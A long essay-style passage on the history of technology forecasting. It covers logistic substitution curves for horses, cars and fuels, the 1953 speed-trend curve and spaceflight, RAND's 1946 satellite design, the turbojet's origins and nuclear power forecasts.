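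Nakicenovic drew his line decades later, but a forecaster at the time could have done almost as well. The United States had 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and just under 80,000 in 1905, when it had about 3.3 million horses and mules off the farm. If the number of animals was the same in 1900, the ratio of vehicles to animals rose almost tenfold in five years, and a line through the two points reaches equality in 1913, four years too early. Flink gives 458,500 vehicles for 1910. With the animals still at 3.3 million, a line through 1905 and 1910 reaches equality in about 1916. The forecaster could have drawn either line without knowing anything about engines. She would not have needed to guess whether steam, electric or petrol cars would win, since the count includes all three.

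The data are rough, as Nakicenovic admits. He counted animals because nobody had counted the carriages, and many wagons needed more than one horse. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago* puts the number of horses in American cities in 1900 at 3 to 3.5 million, which is at least consistent with his figure. He also applied the curve to factory output, where cars overtook buggies and other carriages in 1914. Neither count covers the 22 million animals that worked on farms, which matters when people cite the horse as a precedent for human workers.

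Market share also doesn't measure the size of the market. In the late 1920s many analysts thought that Americans had nearly all the cars they wanted. According to Nakicenovic, they were seeing cars finish replacing horses, and the number of cars kept growing, to 125 million by 1983. Surfaced roads spread on a different timetable from cars. About 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, when there was hardly any motor traffic, and the share did not reach half until the 1940s. Wells had expected motor companies to build roads for their own vehicles, but in America the first surfaced roads served horses, and cars began using them later.

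### A timetable for coal and oil

Energy seemed to suit the method even better, because the records covered more than a century. *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (Marchetti, 1975) applied the substitution rules to fuels, with the aim of forecasting. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) tried the method on about 300 examples. Worldwide, a new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% of the market to 50%, so the growth rate *a* was only about 0.046 a year. The shares behaved as though the energy system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock", returning to their lines after wars and depressions pushed them off.

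They had good reason to trust the lines, because the curves they fitted to data from 1900 to 1920 alone stayed close to the record for fifty years, through a depression and a world war. The largest error they mention was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas.

Fisher and Pry's formula covers only two competitors, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic added a rule for more. New fuels rise along their own lines, and old ones fall along theirs regardless of what the newcomers do. The oldest fuel that is still gaining gets whatever share is left. If the lines for some future year put coal at 10%, oil at 30% and nuclear power at 6%, and gas is the oldest fuel still gaining, the rule gives gas the remaining 54%, whether or not anyone has planned the pipelines. A gas forecast made this way is therefore largely a forecast that coal and oil will decline as predicted.

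In 1979 the curves implied a fairly rapid end for coal, a large role for gas over the next fifty years and a negligible one for solar and geothermal energy. In West Germany oil would virtually disappear by 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic called the exercise exploratory and said its weakest point was nuclear power, which was too new to have a reliable slope. They cautiously assumed it would supply 6% of the world's energy in 2000, which turned out to be about right.

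The forecasts for the older fuels were badly wrong. By 2008, according to a passage by Smil in Achgut's *Energie Realismus*, gas supplied about 24% of the world's commercial energy, less than half the share forecasters had predicted in the early 1980s. Coal supplied nearly 29%, and its share had been rising for several years as China built power stations. Oil still provided more than a third of Germany's energy in 2000.

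Energy Skeptic's *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century* reposts an essay in which Smil blames such failures on forecasters who ignored how slowly energy systems change. This is a good criticism of people who promised quick success for a new source, but it fits Marchetti and Nakicenovic less well, since they had allowed a new fuel a century to reach half the market. Their main mistake was to assume that the old fuels would decline on schedule. Forecasters who used more conventional methods also did poorly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy forecasting* describes a review by Koomey and his co-authors, who found that American forecasters between 1950 and 1980 had underestimated surprises, such as how much the country would cut energy waste after the oil embargoes.

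The close fit to the past was also less impressive than it looked. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no figures for wood after 1950 and assumed that the world burned too little of it to matter. Smil estimates that wood, charcoal and crop residues still supplied about 10% of the world's energy in 2006, and that their use had roughly doubled during the twentieth century. In 1986 Nakicenovic noticed that coal and gas in America had been off their lines for ten years, but suggested that they might return because earlier departures had sometimes lasted more than two decades. If departures that long are allowed, it could take decades to find out that a line is wrong.

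Fuels are also less interchangeable than cars and horses. Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, warned that simple models of competition mislead because technologies often support one another, as oil and the car do. If oil was to vanish from West Germany in twenty years, drivers would need another fuel. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suggested liquefied natural gas, hydrogen or methanol, but the country had neither the cars nor the filling stations for any of these. A forecaster who knew only a little about how people used oil had reason to doubt the curve, and an engineer who knew how far each substitute was from being ready for sale would have doubted it more.

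Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, has since fitted the model to data from 1965 onwards and found a pattern very different from that of the previous hundred years. Renewables, which had almost no share before about 2029 in the 1979 curves, now grow rapidly and reach around 30% by the middle of the century, about the same share as gas and as coal and oil combined. But Modis treats coal and oil as a single competitor, which hides the recovery of coal. Anyone drawing these lines has to decide first which things compete, which was easy for cars and horses because they carried the same people along the same roads.

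## The speed curve of 1953 and spaceflight

A chart of record speeds, unlike one of market shares, can include vehicles that never competed, such as a horse and a rocket. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the American rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine reported that officers of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew such a chart in 1953. They used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity (about 17,000 miles an hour, enough to keep circling the earth) late in 1957 and escape velocity (about 25,000, enough to leave for good) shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The official announcement, which Air Force Magazine (2007) reprinted, gave its speed as about 8,000 metres a second, or 17,900 miles an hour. In January 1959 a Soviet probe reached escape velocity and flew past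 the Moon.

If Stine was right, the officers made a remarkably good forecast. But he wrote after the event, and he worked closely with a former chief of the same office. A limited search found no copy of the 1953 chart and no account of it independent of Stine's. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988) describes the Air Force's five main technology forecasts between 1945 and 1986, and the chart is not among them. However, a chart made for briefings could easily have left few records.

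Stine says the officers drew the curve to convince people that spaceflight was coming and that the Air Force should act. Spaceflight certainly had doubters. *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes* (Salter, 1952) was one of the earliest serious American papers on human spaceflight. The historian R. Cargill Hall, in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, thinks Salter chose that title to avoid ridicule from his colleagues.

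### Rebuilding the curve

Stine lists the points, so anyone can redraw the chart. He gives the last aeroplane speed as Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound), or about 1,300 miles an hour at high altitude.

| Vehicle | Early speed (mph) | Later speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Person on foot | 4, walking | 10, running |
| Horse | – | 30, about 2000 BC |
| Ship | near 0, as a raft | 40, in 1800 |
| Train | 10, in 1830 | 128, in 1905 |
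| Aeroplane | 30, in 1903 | 1,300, in 1952 |

Some of these points are wrong. No ship sailed at 40 miles an hour in 1800, and a century later the turbine destroyer that impressed Wells had only just reached 41. But correcting them doesn't change the general pattern. The speed of each kind of vehicle follows an S-curve and levels off. Its successor often starts slower than the record, as the aeroplane did in 1903, but later overtakes it and keeps the envelope rising.

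The envelope also rises faster and faster. Between the horse and the train of 1905, the record doubled about once every 1,900 years. Stine puts aeroplanes at 200 miles an hour in the 1920s, so the next doubling took roughly thirty years, and from then until 1952 the record doubled about every ten years. Steady doubling would make a straight line on logarithmic paper, but the line bends upwards because the doublings came at ever shorter intervals. Stine says the line still bent when he compressed the time scale as well.

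Getting from these points to late 1957 is harder. Aeroplanes flew at about 700 miles an hour in 1947 and, on Stine's dates, at 1,300 in 1952. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic paper reaches orbital velocity in about 1973. Stine's second date is a little early, because nobody flew at Mach 2 until November 1953, and correcting that alone moves the answer to about 1979. He reports that science fiction writers who used a straight exponential expected spaceflight around 1975.

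The officers could have forecast 1957 by including uncrewed rockets on the chart. In February 1949 an American two-stage rocket reached about 5,150 miles an hour. A line from 200 miles an hour in 1925 through that point reaches 17,000 around the start of 1958. But a line from 500 in 1938 through the same point reaches 17,000 in late 1954, so the date depends on which points the forecaster chooses. She also has to know that a rocket belongs on the chart because it can keep accelerating where there is no air, which is technical knowledge, though elementary.

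The officers probably knew the more useful fact that a satellite needs a speed of 5.1 miles a second, only 16% more than the 4.4 a rocket needs to hit a target 6,000 miles away. Hall records that the Air Force had been responsible for American long-range missiles since 1950. Anyone who expected an intercontinental missile in the later 1950s had good reason to expect a satellite soon after it, even without a chart. Sputnik was launched on a type of Soviet missile that had first flown its full range six weeks earlier.

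Some of the accuracy was probably luck. Scientists had fixed 1957–58 for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of observations, and in October 1954 they called for it to include satellites, according to the introduction to the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955). The White House announced an American satellite in July 1955 (NASA, *Vanguard*). The programme gave the United States and the Soviet Union a deadline that nobody could have predicted from past speeds.

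After Sputnik, forecasters turned to predicting human spaceflight. The editor's introduction to Stine's essay lists the dates they gave, including those from I. M. Levitt, director of the Fels Planetarium, and from *Look* magazine, which pooled expert opinion.

| Forecast | First person in orbit | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 (in space) | about 2000 |
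| *Look*, start of 1958 | 1970–1980 | 1990s |
| Stine, about the same time | 1967 | – |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by the end of 1961 | 1967–1969 |
| What happened | April 1961 | July 1969 |

By 1960 *Look* had both dates right. Its sources had seen two years of launches and knew what the two governments were planning. Stine was a rocket engineer, but his own guess for a person in orbit was six years late. In the 1961 essay he used the curve to predict that a crew would reach escape velocity "much sooner than anyone believes possible". Apollo 8 came very close to that speed on its way to the Moon in December 1968, about when *Look* had led its readers to expect.

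### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Stine then extended the curve and wrote that the "speed trend curve alone predicts" that vehicles with crews would achieve "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He thought even this might be too conservative. A curve can rise without limit by a fixed date if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose speed doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on. The intervals never add up to more than twenty years, so the speed passes every limit within that time. A forecaster who extends such a curve has already assumed that speed will become infinite, and the data only help to estimate when.

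Stine found the same shape of curve in every trend he examined. He predicted that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the whole sun generates, and that early in the twenty-first century there would not be enough room on earth for everybody. He dismissed birth control as a way out because the population curve showed no sign of levelling off. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, largely because people have had fewer children.

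A forecaster could have found the flaw in the forecast about lifespans by checking a table of deaths by age, without knowing any medicine. American life expectancy at birth had risen from 47 years in 1900 to about 70 in 1960, mainly because far fewer children and young adults were dying. Once nearly all children survive, only a steep fall in deaths among the old can keep life expectancy rising.

Stine admitted that a trend curve "doesn't tell you how it is going to happen". He had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, and he concluded that a major scientific breakthrough, perhaps an anti-gravity machine, must be coming within twenty years. The officers of 1953 had extended the curve to speeds that a rocket might reach, but Stine extended it to speeds that no known machine could approach and took this as evidence that somebody would invent one. Gilfillan had trusted that pilots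 would find a way to fly in fog because he could list many separate attempts to do it, whereas Stine had no such list for anti-gravity.

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, had also ruled out infinite speed. Under the theory, no vehicle can reach the speed of light, 671 million miles an hour. But this limit is about 27,000 times escape velocity, so it implied that Stine's curve must bend but not where.

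### Why the record stopped rising

In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,791 miles an hour, and nobody has gone appreciably faster since. Any capsule that falls to earth from the Moon arrives at about that speed, so further Moon flights can hardly change the record. Uncrewed probes have gone much faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles an hour in 2024 by falling towards the sun. Other measures of spaceflight also kept improving. For example, *How Predictable Is Space Exploration?* (Howell, 2020) fits a rising exponential to the working lives of spacecraft.

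The most basic obstacle to higher speeds is energy, which grows with the square of speed. A pound of anything in orbit has about 160 times the energy of a pound aboard an airliner flying at Mach 2. A rocket's launch weight grows even faster with speed because, like the Rocket Belt, a rocket has to lift its own fuel. A typical four-stage design from the 1940s weighed 467 pounds at launch for every pound that reached orbit. Doubling the final speed with similar stages would take roughly eight of them, and the launch weight would be 467 times 467, or about 218,000 pounds for each pound of payload. The formula behind this had been in print since 1903, and a forecaster in 1961 could have used it, with school mathematics, to conclude that chemical rockets could carry people to the Moon and back but could not keep doubling the speed record.

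Supersonic airliners were much lower on the curve, and they did not last. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and the British and French Concorde in March 1969. The Tu-144 made only 55 flights with passengers, in 1977 and 1978. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France flew it, with fourteen aircraft between them. The United States Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before the company had built one. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, but no airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde. Ordinary jets cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

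Air resistance explains part of this. In air of the same density, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so an aircraft needs about eight times the engine power to go twice as fast. It can reduce drag by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but it still heats up. If M is the Mach number, air that comes to rest against the aircraft has an absolute temperature 1 + M²/5 times that of the surrounding air. When the surrounding air is at −56°C, that gives about 117°C at Mach 2 and 334°C at Mach 3. Aluminium can withstand 117°C for years, but not 334°C. Concorde's designers chose aluminium and stayed near Mach 2, while Boeing wanted to fly at Mach 2.7 and planned to use titanium. Aerodynamicists knew the formula well in the 1940s, but a forecaster would have needed some engineering knowledge to see what it meant for an airliner.

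A forecaster in 1961 could have foreseen the noise problem without knowing how a supersonic aircraft worked inside. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, and people near air bases had been complaining about the bangs for years. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to several sonic booms a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left Concorde mainly with routes over the sea. Concorde carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic on roughly the fuel that a jumbo jet used to carry four times as many. Anyone who asked how many people would pay for that, and where the aircraft could fly, had reason to doubt that supersonic travel would replace ordinary air travel.

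Governments had paid for most of the upper part of the curve, and they stopped. Edward Hall (1967), in *An Economical Approach to Space Transportation*, put the cost of reaching orbit at about $14,000 a pound and said this cost limited the use of space. NASA's spending had risen about eightfold between 1961 and 1966, to 4.4% of the federal budget, and another eightfold rise would have taken more than a third of the budget. Although a forecaster in 1961 could not have predicted the year of the cuts, she could have known that much of the spending came from rivalry with the Soviet Union and asked what would happen to the curve once one side had won.

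### RAND's satellite

Fifteen years before Stine's essay, engineers had forecast spaceflight by designing the vehicle. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces learned that the Navy was studying satellites and gave Project RAND, then part of the Douglas Aircraft Company, three weeks to produce a study of its own. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) concluded that a satellite was possible with existing technology. It proposed a four-stage rocket that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, as the German V-2 did. The rocket would weigh 233,669 pounds and put 500 pounds of instruments into orbit at about 17,000 miles an hour.

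In the study, engineers worked out details of spaceflight that could not be read from a speed curve. They first considered an orbit 100 miles up, but their calculations of air drag showed that a satellite would have to be 300 to 400 miles up to stay in orbit for many circuits. They found that acceleration during launch need not exceed what a person could stand, and hoped that later satellites would carry people. They proposed wings to bring the vehicle down slowly enough to survive the heat. Crews later returned safely from orbit, but the first ones came down in blunt capsules with heat shields and parachutes. No crew returned from orbit in a winged vehicle until the Space Shuttle flew in 1981.

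RAND estimated that the project would take about five years and $150 million. On that schedule, the satellite would have flown in about 1951 if the government had started at once. RAND admitted that the cost estimate was weaker than the engineering, calling it very rough and hurriedly prepared. The engineers estimated $50 million for the basic vehicle from aircraft industry practice, then arbitrarily assumed another $50 million for engines and controls and a third $50 million for instruments, launching and transport. About six years later, a paper in the CIA's files, headed *RAND Report*, estimated that a satellite would take six to eight years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

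Nobody can say whether the five-year estimate was right, because the Defense Department put off building a satellite. In 1948 a group of civilian scientists had advised the Department that a satellite was clearly feasible, but that neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use worth its cost. According to Hall, RAND's staff agreed by the early 1950s that the best use was to photograph the Soviet Union. The United States launched its first satellite, which weighed about 31 pounds, on 31 January 1958, almost four months after Sputnik.

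The engineers were right about the destination and, broadly, the machine, but they could not tell from their design when anyone would pay for it. They did foresee what would make governments pay. They expected an American satellite to have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb's explosion. Nine months later one of them, Jimmy Lipp, asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" if the United States suddenly found that another nation had launched one first, in a passage that RAND now quotes.

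For the more distant future, they put their hopes in atomic energy. They thought that if engineers could harness it for rockets, spaceships of moderate size might even serve as transports between continents. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s, but none has ever flown.

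## The jet engine and nuclear energy

The fastest aeroplanes on Stine's chart had no propellers. A German racing aeroplane with a piston engine reached 469 miles an hour in 1939, but since the Second World War every holder of the overall speed record has used a jet or a rocket. Record speeds kept rising through this change of engine. Nobody could have predicted the change from the record of piston engines alone, because they were still improving when the first jet flew. The history of explosives gave even less sign of nuclear energy, since the best explosives of 1945 released only two or three times as much energy per kilogram as gunpowder. In both cases, a few people first saw the possibility through physics.

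### Propellers near the speed of sound

The historian Edward Constant called this situation a "presumptive anomaly" in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). It arises when a technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under some future conditions or that a radically different system would do much better. Constant's main example was the propeller. In the 1920s aerodynamicists realised that aeroplanes used much of their engine power to overcome avoidable drag, and that a streamlined aeroplane might approach the speed of sound. The same theory implied that its propeller would lose efficiency before it reached that speed.

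The tip of a propeller moves faster than the aeroplane because it circles as well as going forward. If a propeller ten feet across turns 1,500 times a minute, its tips circle at about 535 miles an hour. When the aeroplane flies at 300 miles an hour, the tips move through the air at about 613 (the square root of 535² plus 300²). When it flies at 450, the tips reach about 699. Sound travels at about 680 miles an hour at 30,000 feet, so at that height the tips are supersonic when the aeroplane is flying at two-thirds of the speed of sound. Shock waves then form on the blades, and the propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power.

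Constant argued that this reasoning led a few people to look for another engine. Two of them were Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, and Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen. They arrived at the turbojet independently. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas turns a turbine before leaving as a jet. The turbine only drives the compressor.

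Virginia Dawson disputes part of this account in *Engines and Innovation*, a history published by NASA (2023). She found little evidence that propeller tips influenced either man, and thinks the simplicity of the turbojet attracted them. By then, piston engines had extra cylinders, superchargers to feed them air at high altitude, and coolers for the superchargers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), Whittle told a financier in 1935 that such engines had "hundreds of parts jerking to and fro". But in a 1928 student thesis he had also argued that fast long-range aircraft would have to fly very high, and doubted that pistons and propellers would suit them there. This is also a presumptive anomaly, but it concerns thin air more than propeller tips.

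Most engine specialists saw no anomaly. Roy Fedden, who designed engines at Bristol, wrote in 1933 that he expected no radical change, and that any new kind of engine would probably appear in cars before aeroplanes. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney told another inventor, Vladimir Pavlecka, that a jet engine wouldn't work and wouldn't be useful even if it did.

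A forecaster who ignored engines could have done better than that. Time reported that the speed record had risen from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to 440 in 1936. Extending that rise by the same number of miles an hour each year gives 552 for 1945, and extending it by the same percentage each year gives about 915. In November 1945 a British Meteor jet set a record of 606. Time's report was about an aerodynamic limit. George Lewis, research director of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical laboratory, had put the highest possible speed at 575 "with present wing design", but the Meteor exceeded that with straight wings. Still, the forecaster would not have known from the speed records that the aeroplane needed a new engine, which would have mattered to a company that made piston engines.

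### Thirteen pounds per horsepower

Several people had analysed jet propulsion by then and rejected it. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards compared a jet with an ordinary engine and propeller at 250 miles an hour, the highest speed anyone was then considering. He found that the jet would burn four times as much fuel, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of Hansen's *Engineer in Charge* (1986), or five times as much, according to Dawson.

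Buckingham's choice of speed largely settled the answer. If the exhaust leaves the engine at speed J and the aeroplane flies at speed V, the share of the jet's power that pushes the aeroplane along is

2V/(V + J)

and the exhaust carries off the rest. With an exhaust at 1,500 miles an hour, the share is 29% at 250 miles an hour but 50% at 500. A good propeller manages about 80% at the lower speed, and much less once its tips are supersonic. Hansen finds nothing wrong with Buckingham's analysis, only with his assumptions, which included turbines as heavy as those in industry. NACA's engineers nevertheless accepted the conclusion until 1939, when one of them, Eastman Jacobs, had a colleague rework the problem for 500 miles an hour. By April 1940 they thought jets deserved an experiment.

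Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, describes another, more basic objection to the gas turbine. Metal parts can stand only so much heat, which limits how much more work the turbine can produce than the compressor uses. Suppose that perfect parts would give 100 units of work from the turbine and need 60 for the compressor. If both are only 70% efficient, the turbine gives 70 and the compressor needs 86, so the machine can't keep itself turning. If both are 85% efficient, the turbine gives 85 and the compressor needs 71, which leaves 14 units to push the aeroplane. Whittle noticed that other engineers took the usual low efficiencies as inevitable, but he expected big improvements. He also knew that cold air at high altitude and the aeroplane's forward speed would both help.

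In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported to the Navy on gas turbines for ships. Its members included Kettering and von Karman, who would direct *Toward New Horizons* five years later. The committee also considered gas turbines hardly feasible for aircraft. It thought they would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, even at the higher temperatures that engineers hoped to reach soon, while aircraft piston engines weighed about 1.1. An aircraft powered by von Ohain's jet engine had already flown in secret in August 1939.

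Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941. It weighed 623 pounds and gave 850 pounds of thrust, and the aeroplane reached 334 miles an hour. Horsepower is thrust in pounds times speed in miles an hour, divided by 375, so the engine produced about 757 horsepower and weighed 0.8 pounds per horsepower. If it lost a quarter of its thrust in flight, it would have weighed 1.1 pounds per horsepower, the same as a piston engine, which also needs a propeller. Even the committee's lower figure for weight per horsepower was more than ten times too high.

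The committee wrongly assumed that a turbine for an aeroplane would resemble one for a factory or a ship. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, industrial gas turbines weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, which discouraged Army planners from using them in aircraft. Owners of industrial turbines wanted them to run for years and save fuel, so they paid for thick casings and bulky heat exchangers. A fighter could do without both. As late as 1942, turbine blades that lasted more than 25 hours were an improvement. The committee had technical knowledge, and it rightly recommended that the Navy develop gas turbines, which now drive many warships. For aircraft, it needed somebody to ask how much of the weight was physically necessary and how much was there to meet industrial customers' requirements.

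In April 1941 people in England told General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army's air forces, that piston engines would disappear from fighters within ten years and from all aircraft within fifteen. According to NASA's history, he replied that he was enthusiastic but "not super-enthusiastic", because in thirty years of aviation he had seen too many inventions that were supposed to revolutionise everything. The forecast for fighters was nearly right, since by 1951 the leading air forces were ordering almost no fighters except jets. But most airliners still had piston engines in 1956, and many small private aeroplanes have them today.

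Specialists could also predict correctly which design would win but misjudge when it would be ready. The American committee on jet propulsion that began work in 1941 left out the makers of piston engines and included makers of steam turbines. Its members favoured the axial compressor, which passes air straight back through rows of blades. Whittle and von Ohain also expected the axial design to win eventually, but they began with the centrifugal compressor, which flings the air outwards and is much easier to build. The axial design did win, but centrifugal engines were already flying while the blades of American axial engines were still breaking from vibration on test stands.

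### What atomic masses revealed

Physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms contained long before anyone knew how to release it. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change gives out at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. Soddy explained this to the public in *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), and Wells based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on that book. In the novel a professor tells his audience that the atoms in about fourteen ounces of uranium contain at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. That is roughly 1.2 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, about a seventh of what fission releases, which is close for an estimate made before anyone had discovered fission.

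After 1919 Francis Aston, a physicist at Cambridge, made better estimates possible by weighing atoms precisely. Under Einstein's formula E = mc², any loss of mass corresponds to a release of energy. Four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.7% more than one helium atom, so turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium would release about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules. Aston's 1927 curve showed that medium-weight atoms have the least mass per particle in the nucleus. Splitting a heavy atom into two medium-weight ones would therefore also release energy, equivalent to slightly less than a thousandth of the heavy atom's mass.

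A kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope that later powered the first atomic bomb, contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, and each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Fissioning every atom would therefore release 8.2 × 10¹³ joules, about twenty million times the 4.2 × 10⁶ joules released by a kilogram of TNT. The uranium would lose about nine-tenths of a gram of mass.

### Moonshine

In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that people who looked to atomic transmutation for power were talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the meeting, uses the phrase "the merest moonshine". In a fuller version that his biographer printed, he said physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and were probably never likely to.

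He had good reasons for the first half of that. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium by firing protons at it. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles). But with protons of half a million electronvolts, only about one in a hundred million split an atom, so they had to put in about three million times as much energy as they got out. Better equipment could not close a gap of that size, because nuclei repel protons and most protons miss. Rutherford's mistake was to generalize from the methods he knew to all methods, as Newcomb had done with flying machines. The missing piece was the neutron, which nuclei don't repel because it has no charge. Rutherford already knew about it and expected it to become a very powerful research tool.

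Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Berlin, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *England 1933* (1967), a transcript of his reminiscences, he says the idea came to him as he crossed a street. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split could cause two more. After 81 doublings, such a reaction would involve about as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He says he knew what such a reaction would mean because he had read *The World Set Free*.

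Szilard did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, because published masses suggested that it could break up into two helium nuclei and a neutron and release energy. But the published mass of helium was wrong. Beryllium is about 0.02% lighter than those three pieces combined, so it is stable. An error that small still allowed physicists to estimate the energy of the atom well, but not to pick the right element. Szilard told the physicist Patrick Blackett that he wanted a large mass of beryllium, and Blackett advised him to try Russia. He also considered paying somebody to test all 92 elements, at a cost of about £2,000.

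Szilard tried his concept with beryllium and failed, a colleague recalls in an interview for Web of Stories. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* omits this and says the concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago. The concept worked only after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1938 and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium had split, and calculated from the known masses that each split turned about a fifth of a proton's mass into energy.

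The energy figure had been available for years by then, but it didn't show when the energy would be put to use. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, and Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934. He dated the first commercial atomic engine to 1953, a year before a Soviet reactor began supplying a little electricity to the grid. But he admitted in a 1921 preface that he had set the story late partly to avoid straining his readers' belief. His bombs were also unlike real atomic bombs, since airmen dropped them by hand and they went on exploding for weeks.

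### Too cheap to meter

By the 1950s engineers had working reactors, so forecasters no longer had to guess how nuclear power would be produced. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". The Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency later published forecasts of nuclear capacity.

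| Forecast | For | Forecast capacity (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | US, 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1967 | US, 1980 | 120–170 | 52 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | US, 2000 | 1,200 | 98 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974 | World, 2000 | about 4,450 | about 350 |

The first forecast was too low. The rest came after American utilities had begun ordering reactors in large numbers, and the Commission's forecasters apparently expected the boom to continue. They also assumed that demand for electricity would keep doubling about every ten years, as it had for decades, but demand grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973.

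Seventy-five American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 also cost about three times their original estimates on average, even after allowing for inflation. Suppose a station costs $1,000 for each kilowatt of capacity, its owners need a tenth of that back every year, and it runs for 7,000 hours a year. Each kilowatt-hour must then earn 1.4 cents before anyone pays for fuel, staff or power lines. If the station costs $3,000 for each kilowatt, the figure is 4.3 cents. Nuclear fuel has twenty million times the energy of TNT, but that does not reduce the cost of building the station, which owners would have to recover even if the fuel were free.

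Hyman Rickover, the engineer who was building the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, had warned about costs in 1953. He wrote that reactors on paper are simple, small, cheap and quick to build, while real ones are late, expensive and held up by apparently trivial problems such as corrosion. His knowledge of how reactors work inside would have helped a forecaster. But the Commission, which had been set up partly to promote the industry, employed plenty of engineers and still published the forecasts in the table.

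An accurate forecast of reactor costs in one country might have been wrong for another. By 2000 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors and the United States about a fifth, although the French reactors were based on an American design by Westinghouse. The French state had ordered them in long series through a single national utility, while American orders were divided among dozens of companies that kept changing the design.

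### Physical limits against historical analogies

Some people who debate the future of artificial intelligence conclude that forecasters should study physical limits rather than history. They say anyone can choose a convenient precedent, citing the Wright brothers to show that experts are too cautious or the flying car to show that enthusiasts are too hopeful. By contrast, people early in the twentieth century could have used a table of atomic masses, but not a chart of conventional explosives, to foresee how much nuclear weapons would matter.

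The paper is right that extending the chart could never have produced a factor of twenty million, and the calculation from masses needs almost no engineering. The example is slightly anachronistic, because nobody knew before 1939 which atoms uranium would split into, but Aston's curve was good enough for an estimate. That estimate gave only the most energy the uranium could release. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split.

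Choosing the right limit can be as hard as choosing the right precedent. Buckingham and the 1940 committee also used physics, but they combined it with assumptions about speed and weight that later engineers did not have to accept. And a limit that allows a device doesn't show that anyone will find a way to build it. Forecasters had some reason to expect success with fast aircraft because, as Gilfillan had argued about fog, there were several possible solutions. In the 1930s separate teams were working on turbojets, rockets and compressors driven by piston engines. Nuclear energy in 1933 depended on a single idea, the chain reaction, and Szilard did not know which element could sustain one.

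The historical record was a better guide to how fast nuclear power would spread. In 1979, with the slow rise of earlier fuels as a guide, Marchetti and Nakicenovic came close with their forecast of 6%, while an earlier forecast by the International Atomic Energy Agency was wrong by a factor of about thirteen. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had an easier task because American reactor orders had collapsed since the agency's forecast, but the physics of uranium had not changed.

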